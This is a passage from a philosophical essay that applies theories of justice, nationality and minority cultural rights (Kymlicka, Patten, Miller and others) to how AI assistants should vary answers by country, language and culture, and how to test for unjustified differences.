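The case for local rules is strongest when a state runs its own assistant for public services, helping people pay taxes, claim benefits and appeal against decisions. The assistant is part of the system that Nagel and Blake describe, since it explains and applies laws that people have to obey. Sangiovanni's argument also applies, because the assistant distributes what the public has paid for. The citizens have good reason to decide together which languages it uses, what it may do without a human official and which applications it handles first. They needn't copy the rules of another country's assistant, just as they needn't copy its tax code.

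But the same relationships make some local rules harder to defend. If an assistant explains appeals clearly in the majority language and badly in a minority one, the state is creating an arbitrary inequality among people it coerces and taxes. For Nagel, the objection to arbitrariness applies to inequalities of this kind. Speakers of the minority language could reasonably complain even if they were better served than anyone in a neighboring country.

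The nurse in Oslo also has a complaint if the assistant serves her badly because she is foreign. The assistant may have to tell her that some benefit is only for citizens, and that rule may or may not be fair. But on either Nagel's account or Sangiovanni's, she has a strong claim to an accurate explanation of the laws she lives under and helps to pay for.

The accounts apply less well to **a school assistant that follows a national curriculum**. Pupils must attend school but cannot vote, so it is a stretch to say that they jointly make the rules, and they haven't contributed much yet. Banai and Kollar's reasoning helps more here because it covers both the child and the citizen she will become. Estonians may reasonably want their schools to spend more time on Estonian history than Peruvian history, and the assistant to teach in the order the curriculum sets. These choices help pupils join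 a conversation that their parents' generation is already having, and pupils miss very little that children elsewhere have.

The interest that justifies a national curriculum counts against one that conceals the government's crimes, because a pupil who has learned a false history will be less able to govern her country with others when she grows up. Miller's condition also counts against it, because people can't revise a national identity if their schools have hidden the events that might make them want to. A school's AI assistant can therefore give more time to some subjects than to others, but it shouldn't deceive a pupil who asks about something the syllabus left out.

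In a harder case, a parliament decides, after an open debate, that the school assistant should refer students with questions about sex to a teacher. A shy thirteen-year-old may then never ask. Citizens have a real claim to decide how schools handle the subject, but she needs the information. Self-determination probably allows the rule if she can easily get a proper answer elsewhere, but this is much less clear if she can't.

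Little of this applies to a company's general assistant that people use worldwide. The company doesn't make laws in its users' names, and its users don't maintain a state together by subscribing. Swedes may be committed to each other, but the company is not a party to that commitment. If it gave Swedish users more careful medical answers than it gave Rwandan users, it couldn't justify this by saying that Swedes owe each other special care. It would need a reason of its own that it could offer to the Rwandan users.

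The company may still have to take account of relationships among its users. France bans the publication of new opinion polls on the day before an election and on election day. If the assistant followed this rule for people in France, it would be respecting a decision French citizens made together about how to run their elections. The reason for the rule comes from the citizens' relationship with each other, and the company only defers to it. This reason justifies the restriction because the decision is democratic and the restriction lasts two days. A government that had never allowed a free election could not use the same reason to justify keeping its critics out of the assistant's answers.

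Maguire's presumptive claim might support a people's complaint of interference against a foreign company that used its assistant to sway the country's elections. The complaint is much weaker if the assistant answers a citizen who asks what happened in her own country, even if her government would prefer to leave the question unanswered, because she is one of the people whose collective affairs these are.

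A company's role can also change. When a ministry buys a general assistant for every school in the country, as the UAE's agreement with OpenAI may allow, citizens have a better claim to help set the assistant's rules, and pupils to be protected from bad ones.

### Protections that shared rules cannot remove

Suppose a democratic parliament votes fairly to bar the public-service assistant from telling married women how to get a court order against a violent husband. Supporters say that families should settle such matters privately. The women live under the state's laws, pay for its services and belong to the nation, so all the relationships discussed in this section apply to them. Those relationships explain why citizens may make rules together, but they do little to justify this rule to a woman who is in danger at home, and shared citizenship seems more like a reason to help her.

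The relational accounts don't permit treating compatriots worse than strangers. Nagel accepts humanitarian duties to everyone, Blake remains concerned with absolute deprivation, and Miller defends basic human rights for people in every country. If Swedes owe a Rwandan woman some concern for her safety, they can hardly owe a Swedish woman less because she is Swedish.

Democratic decisions always have losers, and it is fair to expect a parent who dislikes the set texts to accept the result, since the parent can go on arguing and try to win the next vote. But someone who may be injured or killed before then should not have to accept it. This is true even if most women voted for the rule, since the woman who needs the court order may not have been one of them.

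The same protection has to cover people who don't belong to the nation. A foreign domestic worker whose employer has taken her passport may be unable to vote, may not share the national identity, and may plan to leave within a year. When she asks the government's AI assistant whether her employer may keep the passport, she needs to know what the law says and which office can get it back.

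## How unchosen culture can support group-specific norms

Cosmopolitans usually argue that culture should be ignored because nobody chooses it. Nussbaum called birthplace an accident, and Robbins, in *Cosmopolitanism and boredom*, remarks that no multiculturalist could have written this, since multiculturalists think it matters which culture a person grows up in. But a multiculturalist could agree with Nussbaum and draw the opposite conclusion. If a child born into a small minority isn't responsible for the burdens of belonging to it, perhaps other people should share those burdens, and that may require rules made for her group. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka argued for this in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989), using the same luck egalitarian idea that Caney uses against national privilege.

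### Kymlicka's argument

Kymlicka wanted to show that liberals should support special rights for Indigenous peoples in Canada. In the early debate, as Kymlicka recalls in a later survey, supporters and critics of minority rights agreed that such rights conflicted with liberal individualism. His own argument avoids the conflict by starting from what individuals need:

1. To lead a good life, a person has to be able to choose her aims, and to revise them if she decides they were mistaken.
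2. She can choose only among options that are available and mean something to her, and she gets both the options and their meaning from her culture.
3. So everyone needs a secure culture, whatever they want out of life.
4. Members of some minority cultures lack this security, or pay more for it than members of the majority do.
5. Nobody chooses to be born into a minority, so this disadvantage comes from people's circumstances and not from their choices.
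6. Justice requires correcting unchosen disadvantages, so it can require rights that only members of the minority have.

By "culture" Kymlicka means what he later called a "societal culture", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as one that gives its members meaningful ways of life in everything from schooling and work to religion and leisure. The extra burden in step 4 can arise without any prejudice. The political theorist Alan Patten points out in *Liberal Egalitarianism and the Case for Supporting National Cultures* that a majority can outbid a minority for the land its way of life depends on, or outvote it on which language to use in public.

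The Indigenous example may show less than it seems to. Callan's *Kymlicka on Cultural Rights and Liberalism* notes that Indigenous Canadians also suffered stolen land, broken treaties, forced assimilation and very poor schooling. We can condemn all of this without a theory of cultural rights. If Canada gave them all the liberty and education that justice requires, it isn't clear from Kymlicka's book what cultural deprivation would remain. To isolate the effect of belonging to a minority, we need a case in which nobody has done anything wrong.

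### Two ships

Kymlicka built such an argument from a thought experiment by Dworkin, in which shipwrecked people divide up the resources of an uninhabited island. Everyone gets the same number of clamshells to use as money, and they bid until nobody would prefer someone else's purchases to their own. People who want scarce things have to pay more for them, which seems fair because other people want those things too.

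In Kymlicka's version, passengers on two ships, one much larger than the other, bid by computer before they go ashore. Both ships carry people with a similar mix of ambitions, and everyone is content with what they have bought. When they land, they discover that the two groups have different cultures and languages. The people from the small ship own plots scattered among those of the larger group, and will have to work, go to court and educate their children in a foreign language. A farmer from the small ship may own exactly what a farmer from the large one owns, but she envies him because he can farm, trade and argue with his neighbours in the language he grew up with.

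Group size alone can produce the disadvantage. To use invented numbers, suppose the large ship carried 900 people and the small one 100, and each person has 100 shells. A school and a court that work in one language cost 1,800 shells, however many people use them. If each group pays for its own, members of the large group each pay 2 shells and have 98 left, while members of the small group each pay 18 and have 82 left. If the islanders share the cost of both sets of institutions, everyone pays 3.6 shells and has 96.4 left.

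Under the shared scheme, the island spends nine times as much per head on the minority's institutions as on the majority's. Everyone is left with the same amount to spend on their own aims, although the scheme looks like favouritism if we count spending. A single school and court in the majority language would cost only 1.8 shells each, but the minority would be paying for lessons and trials they could not follow.

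The claim also has limits. If the hundred people had arrived in fifty boats, with two people and a separate language in each, the island would need 51 sets of institutions. These would cost each islander 91.8 of their 100 shells, and hardly anyone would think fairness requires that.

### Whether a culture is an expensive taste

Critics object that being outnumbered is not always an injustice. Patten gives the example of people in a small town who like independent films, while their neighbours prefer Hollywood blockbusters. The local cinema shows what most people want to see, so the fans of independent films have to travel. They didn't choose their neighbours' preferences, and they may not have chosen their own, but few egalitarians would make the neighbours pay for the trips.

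Philosophers call preferences like this expensive tastes. Their stock example is a man who can't enjoy life without champagne. Dworkin thinks society owes the man nothing extra, even if his upbringing gave him the taste, because people should take responsibility for aims they endorse. Dworkin makes an exception for tastes people wish they didn't have, such as cravings.

Kymlicka agrees that people should take responsibility for their choices. *Distributive Luck* (Knight 2012) recounts his example of two equally talented people, one of whom plays tennis all day while the other gardens productively. Taxing the gardener to subsidize the tennis player would be unfair, since either could have lived like the other. Kymlicka also says that Indigenous people who simply chose a way of life requiring a lot of land should bear its cost. But he thinks their culture is the setting in which they choose,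 so it is one of their circumstances.

Patten doesn't think this answers the objection. He asks what a person loses when her culture, which he calls Small, declines beside a larger one called Big. If she comes to value what members of Big value, she still has beliefs to guide her choices, so she hasn't lost the freedom that Kymlicka wants to protect. She would lose it if she stopped finding anything worthwhile. Patten takes this danger seriously for some Indigenous communities, though he notes that the effects of cultural loss are hard to separate from those of poverty and mistreatment. He thinks the same fear would be "faintly hysterical" in Quebec or Scotland. The remaining possibility is that she keeps her old values but no longer has the means to live by them, which puts her in the same position as the man who wants champagne.

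Nationality as a legal status doesn't raise this problem, because a state assigns it and someone can hold a passport without believing anything in particular. But a culture includes beliefs about what children owe their parents, what God requires and how to spend a life. People who endorse these beliefs don't see them as bad luck, just as the believer in Cohen's example doesn't see her guilt that way. Culture is therefore partly a circumstance and partly a set of convictions, and an argument about bad luck applies much more easily to the circumstance.

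Lippert-Rasmussen (2011) reports in *Immigrants, Multiculturalism, and Expensive Cultural Tastes* that Cohen later came to think it unreasonable to expect people to give up an expensive preference they strongly identify with, because this would alienate them from something deep in themselves. On this view, the bad luck is that the preference is expensive to satisfy. A Welsh speaker may be glad to speak Welsh and still regret that so few shops and offices around her use it.

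But Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that cultural preferences are especially deep. An artist may care more about expensive art than about her national culture, and some Danes may only mildly prefer Danish culture to Swedish. If people's claims depend on how deeply they care, a claim doesn't automatically extend to everyone who shares the culture.

### Barry on belief and disability

Brian Barry's *Culture and Equality* (2001) attacks the comparison between a culture and a disadvantage more directly. Courtois, in *Multiculturalism and Equal Treatment*, quotes Barry's contrast between someone who can't drive because of a physical disability and someone whose religion forbids driving. Barry argues that only the disabled person lacks the opportunity to drive. The believer declines it, and would rightly reject the suggestion that her faith is like an "unwelcome burden". So if a law requires motorcyclists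 to wear helmets, a Sikh who won't remove his turban has the same opportunity to ride as anyone else.

Barry, who doesn't think that everything is a matter of either chance or choice, claims that people can't complain when a justified law frustrates their aims. He would let a Sikh boy wear a turban to school, because schools seldom have a good enough reason to ban turbans.

McGann (2012), in *Equal treatment and exemptions*, replies that people can't give up a belief just because it has become expensive. A wine drinker can switch to something cheaper, but nobody can decide to believe that New York is in Canada to save money. McGann imagines a pacifist who can afford university only by accepting a military scholarship that requires him to serve in a combat unit. The place is open to him in Barry's sense, but he doesn't seem to have a real chance to go.

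McGann also uses a distinction that the political philosopher Peter Jones draws between the burdens of a belief and its consequences. Some Jews would refuse pork however anyone prepared it, so for them going without pork is a burden of the belief itself. But if a Sikh can't join the police, that is a consequence of his belief combined with a uniform rule that other people made. He can object to the rule without regretting his faith, so Barry's point about unwelcome burdens doesn't refute his complaint.

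These replies treat only some convictions as reasons for special treatment. McGann restricts his case to goods that everyone should have, such as education and access to jobs. He doesn't think a shortage of halal meat gives a Muslim this kind of claim, because justice doesn't entitle anyone to meat. Courtois bases exemptions on respect for people who are trying to live by their conscience, so an atheist can have the same claim as a believer. The claim can still fail if the law has a strong enough purpose or if an exemption would take the same freedom away from other people. In both accounts, people must hold the conviction themselves to have a claim, and growing up among others who hold it isn't enough.

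### Fragments and languages

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejects an earlier step in Kymlicka's argument. In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), he takes the novelist Salman Rushdie's defence of mixed identities as a model and warns that communities "do not come ready-packaged". Waldron accepts that people need cultural materials, such as stories and examples of how to live, but he denies that these must come from one intact culture. Someone can learn about love from Italian opera and about duty from a Buddhist grandmother. If he is right, step 2 is true, but step 3 doesn't follow.

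Kymlicka answers in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) that this mixing usually happens inside one societal culture. An American who eats Chinese food and reads German fairy tales to her children still uses English every day, with English-speaking schools and employers. This is a good reply, but it shows only that she needs a language she knows well and enough people and institutions that use it, which is much less than a whole culture.

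Patten's repair of Kymlicka's argument relies on language in this way. Consider a woman of seventy in the Peruvian Andes who speaks Quechua and very little Spanish. As younger people move away or switch to Spanish, she can do less and less in the only language she speaks well, from seeing a doctor to following local politics. Her problem, unlike the champagne drinker's, is an inability, because she can't learn Spanish well enough or could do so only with great difficulty. Patten calls this a linguistic incapability and argues that egalitarians should treat it like other unchosen handicaps. He adds that it gives a reason to support the language, but that the burden on other people might outweigh that reason.

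The repair doesn't help the woman's granddaughter, who is fluent in both languages but would prefer to use Quechua. Patten's later book, *Equal Recognition* (2014), supports her claim too. According to Callan, it argues that a state should be even-handed towards the different ways of life that its citizens may permissibly choose. A town could stay neutral about sport by building no sports facilities, but its officials have to speak some language, so it can't stay neutral about language that way. The fairest option is therefore to give each language roughly equivalent support, adjusted for how many people want it and what it costs. This gives large minorities a strong claim, but not the fifty boats of two.

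Callan thinks other demands on public money, such as better schooling for disabled or poor children, will often outweigh this principle. That seems likely, but the principle is still a better basis for minority claims than the survival of cultures, since it starts from what particular people want to be able to do.

It also avoids a problem about immigrants. Kymlicka held that people who emigrate give up some of their cultural rights, because they could have stayed where they were. Jonathan Quong replied that an argument based on unchosen disadvantage would then not justify any accommodation for them, even though Kymlicka supports some exemptions. Lippert-Rasmussen answers that a choice justifies a disadvantage only if the person had options as good as other people's. If two countries were equally pleasant, and a tenth of each population swapped places for the thrill of it, he would see no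 injustice in leaving them with the resulting disadvantages. Most migrants don't have equally good options, and many are escaping poverty. Their children didn't choose to move, and Knight argues in *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* that giving them weaker rights than national minorities is unfair. On Patten's later view, it doesn't matter whether a group consists of immigrants or has lived in the country for centuries.

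### An assistant's defaults

An AI assistant can't avoid cultural choices either. It has to answer in some language, and unless the user tells it otherwise, it has to assume something about what families, meals and working weeks are like. A developer who wants to please as many people as possible will probably choose assumptions that suit the majority. Other users are then at a disadvantage because there are fewer of them, like the people from the small ship.

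Suppose a minority user asks five questions a day and spends two minutes on each correcting the assistant's assumptions. She loses about 60 hours a year. Bad advice that she doesn't recognize as bad is worse. A woman with diabetes who fasts during Ramadan might ask when to take her tablets and get a timetable built around breakfast and lunch. In Jones's terms, her hunger is a burden of her belief, which she accepts, but the dangerous timetable results from her belief combined with a default that someone else chose. An assistant adapted to her needs would recognize that she isn't eating during the day and tell her to plan her doses with a doctor. It would also tell her if fasting might be unsafe for her, because respecting her faith doesn't justify hiding a medical risk.

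The argument for adapting the assistant is that a user gets worse help because the default suits other people, and she can't reasonably avoid this by changing her language or giving up her faith. The argument applies to her as an individual, as moral cosmopolitanism requires, but it doesn't settle who should bear the burden of adapting the assistant.

Teaching a model good Quechua involves collecting text and testing its answers with Quechua speakers, and most of this cost is the same for a thousand users as for a million. At this stage it makes sense to think about groups, and Patten's rule about numbers and cost is a reasonable guide. Once the model has learned Quechua, answering one more person in it costs very little, so an assistant, unlike the island's schools and courts, can respond to what each person wants. The granddaughter may prefer Quechua for family letters and Spanish for her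 tax return. Replying in the language she uses would serve her better than relying on a profile that assigned her a culture.

Suppose a rule requires developers to test medical advice in Quechua before offering it to Quechua speakers. This rule is group-specific, and one reason for it is that people don't choose their first language. It also satisfies the restated step 2, because a developer could explain it to Spanish speakers without treating their interests as less important.

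### The internal dissenter

Adaptation becomes more dangerous when it extends from language to what members of a group may hear. Suppose a young man in Brooklyn grew up in a Hasidic Jewish community, speaks Yiddish much better than English, and has privately stopped believing. He asks an assistant, in Yiddish, how evolution works. He would be assigned to the same cultural group as his parents, and he needs answers in Yiddish as much as they do. But if the assistant also followed the community's view of what young men should read, it would answer in fluent Yiddish and leave out what he wanted to know.

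Jacob Levy's *Classifying Cultural Rights* helps separate these two kinds of adaptation. Its categories include assistance with things the majority can do without help, and internal rules for a group's own members. Providing good Yiddish is assistance, while a filter on the young man's questions would enforce an internal rule. Kymlicka's argument doesn't support the filter, because it starts from a person's need to choose and revise her aims and so can't justify a rule that makes revision harder. In *Multicultural Citizenship*, Kymlicka defends protecting groups from outsiders' decisions but rejects restrictions on members' basic liberties.

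The premise about choice also supports the dissenter. He didn't choose to be born into a small community, so it seems unfair for him to be disadvantaged by its size. But he didn't agree to its rules by being born there either. An adult who enters a monastery has accepted its discipline, though even a monk may change his mind. It would be strange to cite the dissenter's lack of choice when asking a developer to support Yiddish, but ignore it when deciding what he may read in Yiddish.

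His parents might reply that the community won't survive if every teenager can question its beliefs in private with an AI at any hour. Their fear is reasonable. *Cultural Success*, another of Patten's papers, starts by observing that people who are attached to something generally want it to flourish, so it is natural to think that cultural rights exist to help cultures succeed. But a right to success would require enough members to stay, and some may want to leave. Patten's case of Small and Big applies here too. If the young man changes his beliefs after thinking about them, his parents have suffered a loss, but he still has the freedom that the argument for supporting his culture was meant to protect.

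The parents have a better complaint if the assistant treats religious life as a problem to escape from, or presents a secular view of how to live as fact. Correcting that bias would also be fair to the son, who is entitled to an accurate account of the life he is thinking of leaving.

It would be just as wrong to assume that everyone in the community wants to leave. The young man's sister might ask how to keep the Sabbath while she is in hospital, and want an answer within Jewish law. The assistant should give her one because she asked for it, and should include any disagreement among rabbis that affects her case. Her background, like that of the daughter who wants to leave home, is only a clue to her views, since people who share a nationality or religion disagree a great deal. A later section presents measurements of this disagreement within countries.

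A religious body can still decide what it teaches. McGann distinguishes exemptions that individuals use, such as a Sikh's choice to wear a turban, from those that only a congregation can use, such as refusing to appoint a woman as priest. A synagogue could similarly offer an assistant that teaches only its own doctrine, provided it made this clear to users, but this would give it no say over the general assistant a member uses at home.

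The fact that people don't choose their culture therefore supports adaptations that make an assistant more useful to members, such as competent Yiddish or accurate knowledge of Jewish law. Community leaders can help developers with these, and will often know better than the developers what the assistant gets wrong. If the leaders also want the assistant not to answer the young man's question about evolution, they need his agreement, and his asking suggests that he wants an answer.

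## Why equal treatment need not mean identical answers

According to step 4 of the argument, an assistant's norms should not vary by nation or culture. A single norm can still produce different answers in different countries, as when an assistant gives each user their local emergency number. Similarly, a tax office that takes 20 percent of everyone's income sends people different bills.

There are three ways to design an assistant for users in different countries. A group-specific rule bases the answer on the user's nationality or culture. A general rule is the same for everyone but takes into account facts about the user's situation, such as which country's law governs a contract. A third kind of rule gives everyone an identical answer, whatever their situation. The claim that birthplace is arbitrary counts against many group-specific rules, but it does not support giving everyone identical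 answers.

### Two daughters and four questions

Suppose Ana and Dina have each just lost her father. Ana is a citizen of Norvia and Dina of Sarand, two invented countries. Each woman has one brother, and nobody else has a claim on the estate. Norvia's law divides an estate equally among the children, while Sarand's gives a son twice as much as a daughter. If each father left 90,000 euros, Ana gets 45,000 and Dina gets 30,000.

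Both women ask an assistant how to address the family's lawyer in a letter, what a daughter's legal share is, whether that share is fair, and whether a certain sleeping pill is safe.

| Question | Group-specific rule | General rule | Identical answer | What would justify a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How should I address the lawyer? | First name for Norvians, title and surname for Sarandis | The form this lawyer would expect | "Use his first name", which is rude in Sarand | The lawyer's customs |
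| What is my legal share? | A half for Norvians, a third for Sarandis | The share under the law that governs this estate | "A half", which is false in Sarand | A difference in the governing law |
| Is that share fair? | Whatever most people in the user's country think | The arguments about this law, judged by the same standards for every user | One verdict on two different laws | A difference in the laws, or in what each child did for the parents |
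| Is this medicine safe for me? | A different warning for each nationality | A warning that fits her age, weight, health and other medicines | The same dose and warning for everyone | A medical difference, or a different product under the same name |

In the simplest version of the story, the group-specific rule and the general rule give the same answer. But suppose Ana's father had retired to Sarand, so that Sarandi law governs everything he left. An assistant that went by her nationality would tell her to expect 45,000 euros, which is 15,000 too much. An assistant following the general rule would ask where her father had lived and get the answer right.

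The assistant could give Ana and Dina the same correct answer by sending both of them the inheritance law of every country, but each would then have to find the law that applied to her. When the assistant follows the general rule, it finds that law for her. Ana and Dina get different parts of the same long answer, and neither can complain that the assistant denied her something it would have given the other in the same situation.

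With medicines, identical answers can be dangerous. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a test in which a language model had to make the smallest realistic change to a clinical case that would change its answer. In one case, the model raised the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, and its recommended first dose of the blood thinner heparin rose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. Giving both patients 1,500 units would give the heavier one half the dose the model recommended for her. In another case, the model made a demographic change and its answer stayed the same. Ana and Dina may well need different advice about the sleeping pill, for example if one of them is seventy or already takes a sedative, but not because they hold different passports.

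The question about fairness is harder because "that share" is a half for one woman and a third for the other. The assistant can't sensibly give one verdict on both shares, but it should assess the same law in the same way for both women. Suppose again that Ana's father had retired to Sarand, so both daughters are asking about Sarandi law. Its supporters say a son has to support his parents and unmarried sisters out of his larger share. Critics reply that many sons don't, and that a daughter who nursed her father for years gets no credit. Both women should hear both arguments. Under a group-specific rule, Ana might hear that the law is discriminatory and Dina that it reflects the values of her people, although it cost each woman 15,000 euros.

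If the assistant offers its own verdict to Ana but not to Dina, the claim about arbitrariness gives Dina grounds to object. The claim doesn't determine whether the assistant should offer a verdict at all.

### When nationality is relevant

Some group-specific rules are reasonable because nationality is sometimes the relevant fact. France can require its president to be a French citizen, an example from Sylvie Loriaux's chapter of *Sovereign Justice* (Aurélio, De Angelis and Queiroz, 2011) that works like Miller's blue-eyed film role. Similarly, an assistant may tell Dina, but not Ana, which consulate will renew a Sarandi passport.

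More often, nationality is only a clue to the fact that matters, and whether the assistant should rely on it depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Suppose 1,000 Norvians ask about their inheritance and Norvian law governs 950 of the estates. If the assistant guesses from nationality, it misinforms 50 people. Asking where the father lived takes ten seconds, or less than three hours for all 1,000 users. That delay is justified when a wrong guess could mislead someone by 15,000 euros. With the letter to the lawyer, a wrong guess would at worst cause some embarrassment, so the assistant might reasonably guess and let the user correct it.

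A country label may also be less useful to a model than it seems. *The Culture Within* (2026) gave models false statements about a country's norms and found that naming the country did not make any model more likely to resist them. Stating the relevant facts is safer than relying on the model to infer them correctly from a label.

Developers can also make the opposite mistake of training a model to ignore groups altogether. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) criticize the usual assumption that a fair algorithm should ignore race and similar traits. For example, the American military draft applies to men and not to women, so a model that treats the sexes identically will get the law wrong. The researchers tested ten models on 16,000 questions and found that existing methods for reducing bias may backfire when a task requires the model to recognize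 differences between groups.

Wang and colleagues also separate questions of fact, questions of value and mere associations, because each needs a different remedy. This distinction helps with the case of the two daughters. Dina's legal share is a question of fact, and its fairness is a question of value. If the assistant assumes she wants her brother's permission before she sees a lawyer, because many Sarandi women supposedly do, it is relying on an association, and she would have good reason to resent the assumption.

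### Censorship worded as a general rule

A government could object that its restrictions are general rules too. "Leave out whatever the law forbids where the user is" applies to everyone and refers to a fact about the user's situation. It looks very similar to "give the share under the law that governs the estate".

The difference is whether the law changes which answer is true. Sarandi inheritance law makes it true that Dina's share is a third. If Sarand also banned criticism of that law, the ban would not make the criticism false or less useful to her. It would only limit what the company could tell her without penalty, and under the restated step 2 someone would still have to justify the omission to her.

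General wording alone doesn't make a rule fair, because a rule that mentions no group can still work mainly against one. A rule that names a nationality can also be fair, as in the consulate example.

### Miller's two villages

Two users may not be equally well served even if every difference between their answers has a good reason. Suppose the Norvian version of an assistant is excellent on contracts and poor on religious questions, and the Sarandi version has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It isn't obvious whether this is an inequality.

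Miller illustrates the difficulty with two fairly isolated villages of similar size. One has a football pitch and the other has a tennis court, but neither has both. He thinks the villagers have equal opportunities in the sense that matters, because both places have somewhere to play sport. He then supposes that the village with the pitch also has a school but no church, while the other has a church but no school. Hardly anyone would call this equal. Miller regards it as sophistry to invent a category such as "access to enlightenment" and declare that each village has one source of it. A devout person who doesn't believe that a good school makes up for having nowhere to worship would also reject this argument.

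Miller attributes the different verdicts to shared cultural understandings about which goods can replace each other. Within a country, people mostly agree that a school that teaches Russian is no worse than one that teaches Italian, and that a rural bus can meet one person's needs as an underground train meets another's. But they would not accept good schools as compensation for bad hospitals.

Miller thinks these understandings do not extend across countries. If Iceland has better schools and Portugal has better beaches and swimming pools, he doubts that anyone can say whose opportunities are better overall. More data would not settle the question, because the two societies may disagree about what education is for and how much leisure is worth. He makes the same objection to Caney's proposal to compare standards of living. Moellendorf defends Caney in *Equality of Opportunity Globalized?*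 by pointing out that Caney defines "standard of living" as a list of specific goods. The list helps, but Loriaux notes that even "being educated" can mean intellectual training in one society and religious instruction in another.

### Recognizing inequality without a full measure

Cosmopolitans reply that people can often recognize a gross inequality without being able to define equality. Miller anticipates this and grants that a typical citizen of Niger may have worse opportunities than a typical citizen of France on every basic dimension, including life expectancy and literacy, so comparing them doesn't require weighing one good against another. But he thinks this doesn't tell us what equality between countries would mean. He also suspects that people are troubled by how little Niger's citizens have, rather than by how much less they have than the French.

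Butt thinks people can also recognize inequality in some cases where goods have to be weighed. He imagines a country that is far ahead of another in everything except leisure, where it is slightly behind. Everyone in both countries prefers what the richer one offers. It would be strange to say that the difference in leisure makes the two impossible to compare. Butt concludes that institutions should oppose clear inequalities instead of pursuing exact equality. Courts already take this approach when they enforce equal opportunity in hiring. A judge can find that an employer rejected someone because of her race without being able to rank every pair of candidates.

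Christian Barry and Laura Valentini make a different reply in *Egalitarian challenges to global egalitarianism* (2009). Following Caney, they point out that cultural groups within a single country also disagree about the value of different goods, yet most egalitarians still expect the government to decide which goods matter for public policy. This is a problem for Miller because he relies on a shared national culture. But it may show only that comparisons within a country are less reliable than he thinks, not that global comparisons are sound. Barry and Valentini are more convincing when they list goods that matter to people in almost any culture, such as food, shelter, education and some basic freedoms.

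For many AI norms, this is enough. If the Sarandi version leaves out a warning that the sleeping pill is dangerous with alcohol, its users are worse off by any standard Sarandis or Norvians would recognize. Nobody has to work out how many good answers about contracts are worth one good answer about prayer. If the only difference is that one version is better on contracts and the other on prayer, it may be impossible to say that one group is worse served, but a company could still improve each version where it is weaker.

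Butt also suggests that we can roughly detect inequality between countries by checking whether many more people try to move in one direction than in the other. This indicator is attractive because it relies on the judgement of the supposedly disadvantaged people, not on a foreigner's idea of a good life. Something similar could work for assistants. If thousands of Sarandis went to some trouble to reach the Norvian version, and hardly any Norvians did the reverse, that would be some evidence that the Sarandi version was worse. But this test would overlook anything users didn't know was missing, which is a serious weakness when the complaint is about slanted facts.

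### Boxill and the standard of success

The philosopher Bernard Boxill raised a related worry in 1987, in a passage that Loriaux quotes. He compares a bright girl in New York with an equally bright boy in a Hindu society. The girl has a better chance than the boy of becoming a businessperson, and he has a better chance than she does of becoming a priest. Building schools for both careers in both places would not remove the difference, because each society's ethos would still encourage some ambitions and discourage others. To give the two children identical opportunities, the societies would have to agree on what counts as success and raise their children to want it.

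Loriaux tries to avoid the comparison problem by focusing on one goal, a fair chance to benefit from the global economy. This gives her a single standard to apply everywhere, but not every society encourages its members to compete in world markets, and she concedes that her approach would make people's ambitions and ideas of success more alike.

A company could create the same problem without meaning to. Suppose it rates its assistant's career advice in every country by how much users earn five years later. When the boy asks how to become a priest, the assistant would score higher if it persuaded him to become an accountant instead. The company would be applying the same standard to him as to the girl in New York, even though it fits only her ambitions.

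Letting each culture define success is no better. Suppose the boy's society admits only men to the priesthood, and his sister wants to be a priest too. If success for her means whatever her society honours in a woman, an assistant could advise her to marry well and count as serving her and her brother equally. The philosopher Gillian Brock, whom Butt quotes, presents this as a general dilemma for global equality of opportunity. A standard that names particular positions is insensitive to cultural differences, but one that lets each culture choose the positions may be too weak to rule out discrimination. Butt replies that one can respect other ways of life and still deny that a practice is right merely because a culture believes it is.

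An assistant can avoid much of this difficulty by asking each user what they are trying to do. It could help the boy prepare for the priesthood, and tell his sister truthfully who may be ordained, whether anyone is challenging the rule, and what other religious work is open to her. Upbringing still influences what each of them wants, but at least the company isn't adding its own view of what they should want.

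### Changing only the nationality

A company or an outside critic can check for unjustified differences without a complete measure of how well each group is served. The test looks at one answer at a time:

1. Write a question that includes every fact on which the answer ought to depend.
2. Put it to the assistant many times, changing only the user's nationality.
3. If the substance of the answers differs, look for the reason.
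4. Ask whether the user could accept that reason, on the understanding that her interests count as much as anyone else's.

The first step needs the most care. "I'm Sarandi. What is a daughter's share?" is a poor test question because the assistant may reasonably take the user's nationality as a clue to which law applies. A better question states where the father lived, where his property is and who the heirs are. With those facts fixed, Ana and Dina should get the same figure. For the sleeping pill, the question should include the exact product and the user's age, weight, illnesses and other medicines.

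The repetition in the second step matters because a model can give somewhat different answers to the same question. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a similar procedure for testing whether a model's answers depend on who is asking. It removes signs of the user's identity and status from the prompt, keeps every fact relevant to the task, and has a judge score how much the answers to the two versions differ in substance. A score of 0 means no meaningful difference, and 1 means a difference in emphasis only. The judge must not speculate about the cause of a difference, since an answer can be justified entirely on the merits of the case and still differ from what someone else would have received. Whether identity made the difference is determined by comparing many pairs of answers.

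A consistent difference in emphasis on questions about fairness or history deserves more attention than the low score suggests. If Ana regularly gets the critics' case first and at length, while Dina gets it in half a sentence at the end, the assistant is slanting its answers even though both receive the same arguments.

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, proposes tests of whether language models reason impartially about justice. One test swaps the identity labels in a case while keeping everyone's material circumstances the same. Another replaces familiar groups with invented ones, the Orins, Belans and Taves, and specifies each group's size, income, health, opportunities and exposure to risk. Familiar names carry associations, so a model might repeat a conventional opinion about a group instead of reasoning about its situation. If the model's decision changes only when a real group's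 name appears, it is responding to the name. Neuman also suggests reversing the usual roles, making a historically dominant group the poorest, to see whether the model still favours the group it has learned to treat sympathetically.

These are proposals for research, but a company could easily adapt them. It could describe Sarand's inheritance law to the assistant, ask whether the law is fair, and then attach the same description to a real country. If the verdict became harsher or kinder, the company would need to explain the difference. The difference might be justified, because a country's name also brings in its history. Neuman mentions the criticism that asking people to forget race can mean asking them to forget what racism has done. If a real country had passed its law to dispossess a minority, that would be relevant, and a fair test would include the same history in the invented case.

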